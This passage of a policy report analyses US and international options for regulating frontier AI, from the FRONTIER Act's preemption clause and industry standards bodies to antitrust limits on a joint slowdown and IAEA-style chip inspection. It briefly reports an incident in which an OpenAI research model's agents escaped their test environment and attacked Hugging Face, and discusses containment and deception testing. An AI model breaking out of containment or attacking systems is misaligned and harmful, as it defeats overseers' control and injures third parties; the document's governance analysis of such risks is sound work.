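The bill would preempt, or override, state law by barring states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California might still argue that SB 53's duties are not "new", because they were in force first.

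States could continue to enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. They could also regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children from AI-related harm, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but SB 53's would probably remain in force because they fall outside the three areas.

Damages suits should survive too, because negligence and product liability are general laws and the bill gives developers no immunity, although it largely protects IVOs. California's nuisance and deception claims against OpenAI also rest on general laws. But a developer might object to a state court order requiring outside audits, such as the one Florida seeks in its suit against OpenAI, because auditing is one of the three areas.

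Federal law can block damages suits even where Congress has tried to preserve them. In 2000, the Supreme Court threw out a suit by a driver whose Honda had no airbag. The federal standard deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices, and the Court held that the suit would conflict with that choice, even though the statute said that compliance did not exempt anyone from liability. A developer could try a similar argument after an IVO approved its safeguards. Congress could make that argument much harder to win by stating that an IVO's approval does not prevent a suit for damages.

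The bill's supporters have a reasonable case for one national system. A catastrophe would cross state borders, and a developer should not have to report the same incident separately to each state. The case is weaker while existing state laws are so similar, but it would strengthen if more states passed frontier AI laws with conflicting requirements.

Preemption would be easier to defend if the federal duties started first. The bill sets no delay for the preemption clause, but large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks and undergo their first audits. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the first IVO with room for a client received its license. If the department took the full 180 days it has to write the licensing rules, that requirement would start about a year and a half after enactment at the earliest. In the meantime, states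 might be unable to enforce their own laws. Keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began would close the gap.

The preemption could also be permanent, because H.R. 9925 has no end date. The earlier draft from which the bill grew would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return for the preemption, state attorneys general who opt in could sue developers for breaking the federal reporting, audit and verification rules. But only the federal government could change those rules, and New York would lose its power to demand better reports.

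### The arguments over the bill

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte's argument that the bill concentrates on the largest developers and most advanced models, and gives companies "clear rules of the road". He fairly describes who would be covered, but the rules will not be clear until the under secretary has written them.

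Roll Call reports that one safety group said the June draft, known as the Great American AI Act, did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research group, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted narrower preemption of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers, and said a bill with those changes would be an excellent first step.

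In August, after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, asked to add language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). This would be a useful addition. On June 27, OpenAI's staff could see that agents were moving through the network, but few people would have predicted 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so an emergency order would probably have been unavailable. A rule to stop any test whose isolation has failed would have applied that day.

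### Rival proposals

The proposals differ most in who has to make the case about a model's safety, and when.

| Proposal | How it would stop a model | Who would have to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The secretary issues an order, which a court can review later | The secretary |
| Amodei's agency | The agency refuses to allow a release | The developer, if the agency worked like the FAA |
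| Anthropic's draft bill | A court issues an order at the government's request | The government |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress outlaws whole categories of AI in advance | Nobody would need to show that a particular model was dangerous |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for an agency like the FAA that could block a model's release. In aviation, a manufacturer has to show that a new design meets safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. If the evidence is unclear, the plane stays on the ground, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the model stays in use. When a disaster would be thousands of times worse than a delay, the aviation rule is better.

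The FAA, however, checks planes against detailed standards built up over decades, and AI has no such standards. The agency says certifying a new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years, far longer than a generation of AI models lasts. It also relied heavily on Boeing employees when it approved the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before the FAA grounded the plane in 2019. An AI agency with the same powers but too few experts might make the same mistake, or block safe models because it could not tell them from dangerous ones.

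The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is much more modest than Amodei's agency. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

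The benefit of going to court first is that a judge, not a politician, decides before the company loses anything. This need not be slow, since American judges can issue temporary orders within a day. But the government would have to gather enough evidence to persuade a judge while the model was still running. Letting the secretary act first is safer in a real emergency, and a court review much earlier than day 45 would address most of the concern about fairness.

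*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

On the day Trump and six companies signed their voluntary commitment, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill on mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Cruz has long favored light regulation, and in 2025 he introduced a bill that would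 let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

Warner had earlier proposed a narrower check, the Secure AI Act. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The law firm contrasts this with the White House's existing voluntary framework. Three weeks would give government testers more time than they often get now, and the agency has secret knowledge of cyberattacks that private assessors lack. But access before release would come too late for a model that causes harm during development, as OpenAI's did.

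The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced in September, would go furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The case for a ban is that evaluations and emergency orders may not be able to contain a system more capable than the people testing it. Reason magazine objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the definitions would cover AI that people already use. A ban would still face the problem of measurement, because someone would have to test whether a system has the forbidden traits.

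### Where the bills stand

None of these bills has become law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Subramanyam had hoped a committee would amend and vote on the bill that month. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

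The Hugging Face attack increased the pressure to act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described how Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. But lawmakers had not agreed on which powers to create, and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

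If the FRONTIER Act has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Casar has already named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as his priority for that Congress.

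## Whether an industry body could impose the rules

With no federal law on frontier AI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun planning their own regulator. It would be a self-regulatory organization, a private body that an industry funds to make and enforce rules for its members, usually under a government agency's supervision. They are modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers.

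### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private nonprofit, but most of its power comes from Congress. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered securities association, and in practice FINRA is the only one. It can demand a member's records and can fine, suspend or expel the member, and an expelled firm can no longer trade securities for the public.

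The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished. A broker that loses its appeal can then appeal to a federal court.

The Constitution may require that supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not make the final decision on whether a company stays in business. A private AI body that banned a model would face the same objection.

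AI companies could sign a contract that copied FINRA's rulebook, but it would bind only the companies that signed.

| Power | FINRA | A private AI body without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Making companies join | Federal law requires it | Can only invite them |
| Seeing records | A member that refuses can lose its right to trade | Sees what the contract allows |
| Fining members | Can fine any member | Can fine companies that agreed to it, until they resign |
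| Expelling members | The firm has to stop dealing with the public | The company can keep selling its models |
| Government approval and appeals | The SEC provides both | None |
| Protection from antitrust suits | Courts often grant it for conduct the SEC supervises | None |

In the earlier example of two racing companies, a penalty of more than 1 unit made slowing down the better choice for both. A voluntary body could write a fine that large into its contract, but a member would resign if membership was worth less to it than the fine, so membership would have to be worth more than 1 unit. Membership might be worth that much if large customers, insurers or government departments refused to deal with companies outside the body.

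FINRA has a reputation for leniency even though a statute supports its authority. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that it favors the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood a then-record $57 million, and the company took in that much revenue in less than two weeks.

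### Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

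On July 14 Hassabis proposed a permanent alternative. The table combines the plan in his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* with what he told Axios about the board.

| Element | Proposal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly from industry, and enough to hire top experts and pay for large-scale testing | Whether a company could stop paying after a bad result |
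| Board | A majority of independent members, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers | Who appoints them |
| Models covered | Any model above set scores on regularly updated benchmarks, open or closed, from any country | What happens if a developer does not submit a model |
| Review | Voluntary at first, up to 30 days before release | How much time the testers are sure to get |
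| Tests | Cyber, biological and other high-risk abilities, attempts to bypass safeguards, and signs of deception | Which results count as a failure |
| Later stage | A model must pass before its developer can deploy it in the United States | Who decides that the tests are good enough, and when |
| Slowdown | The body could coordinate one among the leading developers | What would trigger it, and whether companies would have to obey |

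The review period of "up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before release would comply with the terms.

The later stage would make the plan enforceable, but the essay gives no date for it. Kahn quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who accepts the practical case for starting with volunteers but says there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. A mandatory system would also need legislation from Congress. The White House was considering putting the new body under the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, but the SEC's power to make companies join a self-regulatory organization covers securities firms, and an executive order could not extend it to AI developers.

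Google's corporate plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), was published a month before the essay and is milder. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" under a federal agency. Before releasing a much more capable model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published framework. Auditors would check this once a year, using a predefined set of documents. The developer could respond to their findings before the report became final, and the public would not see the report. An auditor limited to predefined documents would have trouble finding out what a company had left out of them. Google does foresee audits of the models themselves once good standards exist.

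Hassabis's body would test models from the start, which is an improvement. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that an independent tester is of little use if it sees only what a company chooses to show it. They would write funding and access into the same multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The access would cover models that the company uses only internally, including research models like the one that drove the attack on Hugging Face.

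### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House drafted an executive order to create a regulator run jointly by government and industry, but the order did not win enough support inside the administration. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

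A Chinese summary of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes the design in more detail. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, because CAISI, the US government's testing office, already does some of this work.

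The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The organizers had not yet approached everyone on their lists. Both candidates know the subject well, but METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI as an assessor. If Barnes also advised a body that certified assessors, someone else would have to judge METR.

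Meta's opposition helped to stall the government version. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also publicly objected to new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

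In mid-September Zuckerberg said it was up to each company to make its technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the White House's Joint Commitment, but that agreement leaves the final decision with each company's board. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, found that Meta rejects reviews before release. Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. It would instead give the government partly trained models, along with technical staff. Officials would see a model earlier than under Hassabis's plan, but they would have no power to hold back its release.

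As of late September, the authority had no chief executive and no settled rules on membership. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that its enforcement powers were also undefined. So although its rules had an intended subject, there was no agreement on what would trigger enforcement, what the penalties would be or how decisions could be appealed.

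### Why a joint slowdown raises antitrust questions

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. If companies agree to produce less, they can usually charge more, so courts tend to treat such agreements as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

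A promise by rival developers to pause is, on its face, an agreement to produce less. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a dangerous test result would trigger a pause. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Usefulness for safety |
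|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Low, because rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs its own contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test also stops its rivals | Higher, if all the leading companies sign |
| The companies formally agree to pause together | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output | High, if they can check on one another |
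| A statute orders them to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | High |

A duty to notify rivals, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating would make a pause more credible. Felstead points out that they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A safety motive may not protect an industry body's rules in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional association's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The association argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because much of the risk falls on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation.

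Such a case has already begun. On September 18, 2026, four chatbot subscribers filed a class action in federal court in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements and press reports:

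1. On September 12, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.
2. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation.
3. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

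The plaintiffs treat the first statement as an offer and the second as an acceptance. They also argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew about the legal risk. They do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement to slow down, not just talks about common standards, and that the agreement injured them. METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before will not help their case.

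Even a weak antitrust case is a serious threat because the plaintiffs are asking for treble damages, which are three times their losses. If a court found that an agreed delay had cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the companies would owe $3.6 billion.

Amodei's request for a waiver has critics. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's push for an exemption a ruse. Felstead wants clearer legal protection for safety work but opposes a general exemption for AI companies. He prefers a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

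The Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, and may publish new guidance soon. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new version should address, and their answers included information sharing and the return of safe harbors. A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to work together on safety than the debate over a waiver suggests.

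Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods or agreeing on a form for incident reports, since neither restricts what a company sells. It would help much less with a joint slowdown, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general do not have to follow federal guidelines. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would therefore not have prevented the *Buist* suit. Companies that want to slow down together need Congress to order the slowdown or to give a supervised body the power to order it.

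### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the utilities that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects all the plants.

About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to a plant for two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other plants. They watch the operators at work, look at maintenance and interview employees, then compare what they find with the industry's best practice, which is usually stricter than the law. INPO gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

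INPO cannot close a plant, but its members have several reasons to listen to it. At a yearly meeting, chief executives learn in front of their peers how their plants compare. The utilities' jointly owned insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums for insuring their plants against damage. The utilities also know that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against nuclear power as a whole. Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this shared risk.

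The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, backs INPO's peer pressure with the power to close a plant. Rees describes how INPO criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked much better after that. INPO sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left.

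American reactors became much more reliable, with unplanned automatic shutdowns falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by 2000. The improvement cannot all be credited to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor lid, which both INPO and the NRC had failed to notice in time.

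Industry bodies without a regulator behind them have done worse. American chemical companies started a safety and environmental program called Responsible Care in 1988, after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using the pollution figures that factories had to publish. Members improved more slowly than non-members. At the time, the program had no outside inspections and did not expel members for breaking its rules.

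The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, one of the models Google cites, also began with voluntary standards. In 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people, and investigators found that companies had violated those standards. Two years later, Congress made reliability standards enforceable under a federal agency's supervision.

AI companies have less reason than nuclear utilities to obey an industry body. Frontier developers do not need a license in the US, so no agency can take one away. Most utilities in 1979 also had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing their methods to inspectors from other plants. AI developers compete for the same customers and may gain some when a rival has an accident. But like the utilities, they could all face severe restrictions after a catastrophe caused by any one of them.

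### Expertise, capture and companies that stay out

The best argument for an industry body is that it could change its tests quickly and hire people the government struggles to attract. Hassabis wants to update the tests about every three months, at least at first, while an ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop. Google adds that an industry body could pay market salaries and have staff with security clearances.

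The obvious danger is capture, in which a regulator starts serving the companies it oversees. An independent majority on the board would help, but it may not last. Nguyen and colleagues warn that although FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives, the public members' own conflicts of interest can still pull the board away from the public's priorities. They propose instead that people with no industry money write the standards, AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions run the tests. This is a better design than the three companies' plan, in which the founders would choose the body's leaders, fund it and set the standards that apply to themselves.

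Members can also use safety rules to keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he says he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical pipe kept plastic pipe out of a fire-safety association's building code by paying for new members to join and vote against it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law.

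Even a fair rule can favor large companies. A $10 million set of tests would cost a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue about four hours' revenue, but it would cost a startup with $50 million a fifth of its revenue for the year. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which protects most startups but not a small company that builds a very capable model. The body could charge fees in proportion to revenue and let smaller developers use its testing tools for free.

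Developers of open models cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so a standard that required monitoring would amount to a ban on open models. A ban might be right for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, but companies that sell closed models should not make that decision, because they would gain customers from it. Hassabis's plan to give seats to open-source representatives would partly address this, while the three companies' plan may leave open-model developers out of the first round of evaluations.

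Companies that refuse to join are the hardest problem for a voluntary body. If Meta stays outside the Standards Authority, any delay in releasing a model will hurt Meta's rivals and give Meta time to catch up. Members will then want weaker rules, or will leave. Only a legal duty to join, or to meet the same standard in another way, would remove the advantage of staying outside.

Congress could give an industry body the work it is likely to do well, such as writing test methods and certifying auditors, and require every frontier developer to meet the body's standards. A government agency would approve those standards, decide whether to hold back a model and hear appeals. That agency should not be the Commerce Department unless Congress first deals with the department's duty to promote American business.

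Until then, the Standards Authority's most useful product would be a public, detailed method for testing models and containing dangerous tests. New York's new AI office could ask developers for results in that form. If a company outside the authority ignored the method and its agents harmed someone, a jury could treat its rivals' usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care required.

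## Whether an international body could impose the rules

Congress could make every frontier developer in the United States meet a safety standard, but it could do little about a foreign laboratory that sells nothing to Americans, even though that laboratory's models could harm them.

Most countries depend on AI that companies built abroad. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If agents running on a model trained in Texas hacked a bank in Brazil, the Brazilian government could fine a local business that used the agents, but it would have no right to enter the data center in Texas or read the developer's test results.

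Developers could also avoid a strict rule on training at home by renting chips in a country without one and controlling them over the internet. The US government worries about a similar way around its chip export controls. In November it restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

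Published models are the hardest to control. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A government can order a developer to take the weights off its website, but it can't retrieve copies from thousands of people in other countries. A limit on such models therefore has to apply before publication, in the country where the developer works.

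### Who reports, tests, inspects and punishes

An international body could report evidence, agree on tests, inspect developers or punish violations. Governments have set up bodies for the first two jobs, which require them to give up very little power.

| Job | Who does it for AI | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting evidence | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Can publish findings, but cannot make anyone act on them |
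| Agreeing on tests | The international network of AI safety and security institutes | Can recommend methods, but cannot make members or developers use them |
| Inspecting | No international body with worldwide reach | National institutes mostly need developers' permission; the European Commission has legal powers under the EU's AI Act |
| Punishing | No international AI body | Governments use their own laws; the UN Security Council could order sanctions over a threat to peace, but the United States and China can each veto them |

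The UN panel has 40 members and a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. They made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. This makes it easier for rival governments to accept the panel's findings, but it leaves the choice of a threshold to someone else.

Governments discussed the report in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 UN members. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. According to Tanner and colleagues, in consultations before the dialogue, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments may therefore accept safety rules only in exchange for access to the technology.

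The network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. China is not a member. The institutes have tested the same models and compared their results, which can show when a difference in method has changed a score. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The new name fits their work, which involves no enforcement.

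### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

People who want a stronger body often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not secretly turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspections work as follows:

1. A country signs an agreement that lets the agency inspect it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires this of members without nuclear weapons.
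2. The country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it.
3. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras.
4. If they find a serious problem, they report it to the agency's board, which consists of 35 governments.
5. If the board decides that the country has broken its agreement, it reports the breach to the agency's members and the UN Security Council.
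6. The Security Council or individual governments decide whether to impose sanctions. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its technical help and suspend the country's membership rights.

The inspectors' basic method is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30. It should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

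This method can't find material that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency then wrote a stronger agreement giving inspectors access to more places, but countries can choose whether to sign it. A country can also withdraw its consent. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced the next month that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

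Punishment depends on politics even when the board finds a breach. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The board reported Syria in 2011, but Russia and China opposed action and the Council imposed none.

This model is least useful for AI in its treatment of the strongest countries. The treaty lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons, and in those countries the agency inspects only the civilian sites they offer. An AI agency with the same exemption would miss about 90% of the computing power in the UN estimate.

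### What an AI inspector could count

SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) points out that inspectors can physically examine a nuclear enrichment plant, whereas outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data center. The advanced chips used to train AI models are probably the best thing to track in place of plutonium, because only a few companies can make them and large clusters of them use a lot of electricity.

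The IAEA's 8 kilograms has a rough equivalent in chips. Suppose an agreement covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, and inspectors want to catch anyone who could train one in 90 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and developers achieve 40% of that speed in practice, the number of chips needed is:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000

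If each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, the site would need about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes use. That would be hard to hide from the local power company. But if better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, 3,200 chips would be enough, and they might fit in an ordinary warehouse.

Counting chips shows only what a developer could do, so an inspector would also need records of each training run to see what it is doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check it against the developer's records. An inspector could also run dangerous-capability tests on the finished model at the developer's own site, without taking the weights away.

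Inspecting AI poses two problems that have no good equivalent in nuclear inspection. The first is that nobody can copy plutonium, but a model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive, so inspectors could account for every chip and still miss a stolen copy. The second is that running a model can be dangerous, not just training it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so inspectors would need to see how developers use their models internally. Companies and governments guard that information closely.

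### Altman's forum, the G7 coalition and China's organization

Sam Altman said in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. In the Financial Times on July 1, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He also cited aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models.

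Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Altman's plan with those of two other chief executives. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency and Demis Hassabis wants an industry-funded American body, while Altman would start with an international forum. The forum would use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which countries that give up weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

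A similar idea came up two weeks earlier at the summit of the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies in Évian, France, where AI executives had lunch with the leaders. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said afterwards that the countries and companies were coming together around a forum for "the different democratic countries" to work on standards, which might also help those countries keep their access to frontier models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) adds that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board coordinates financial regulators, but its recommendations are not binding until a government puts them into its own law.

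Access was urgent at the summit because the Trump administration's freeze on Anthropic's models had begun the week before. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

China has gone furthest in setting up an organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Seven more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed it on July 31, according to Fudan University (2026).

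| | Altman's forum | G7 coalition | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Countries and companies that accept its rules | Democratic countries | Any sovereign state |
| Main purpose | Safety standards and expert analysis | Common standards | Cooperation on developing and governing AI |
| Reason to comply | Access to frontier models and markets | Continued access to frontier models | No penalty announced |
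| Main weakness | Little leverage over a country with its own frontier models | Leaves out China | No Western founders and no clear commitments on safety |

Altman's forum offers the strongest incentive to comply, at least for countries that rely on American models. Canada would lose a lot if it were shut out, but China would lose much less because it builds its own models. Members would also need confidence that following the rules would protect their access. The June freeze applied even to American allies, so a US-led forum would need a guarantee of access that the US government could not easily break.

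OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether China belongs in such a body. In May it supported a US-led one that included China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), but a month later Lehane spoke of democratic countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* examines a similar choice for building advanced AI, rather than regulating it. It considers a coalition more feasible than a UN-led project and less vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China, and leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. A coalition of democracies could agree on tests sooner, but each member would still worry that stopping a dangerous project would let China move ahead.

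WAICO would be open to both rivals. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts WAICO's emphasis on development and open-source AI with American export controls. That emphasis suits the many governments whose priority is access to AI. But participants in a discussion organized by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. They also thought it had few African members, although The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African founders.

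### Using market access as enforcement

Even without an international body, a country can influence foreign developers by barring models that fail its standard from its market. The EU's AI Act partly works this way.

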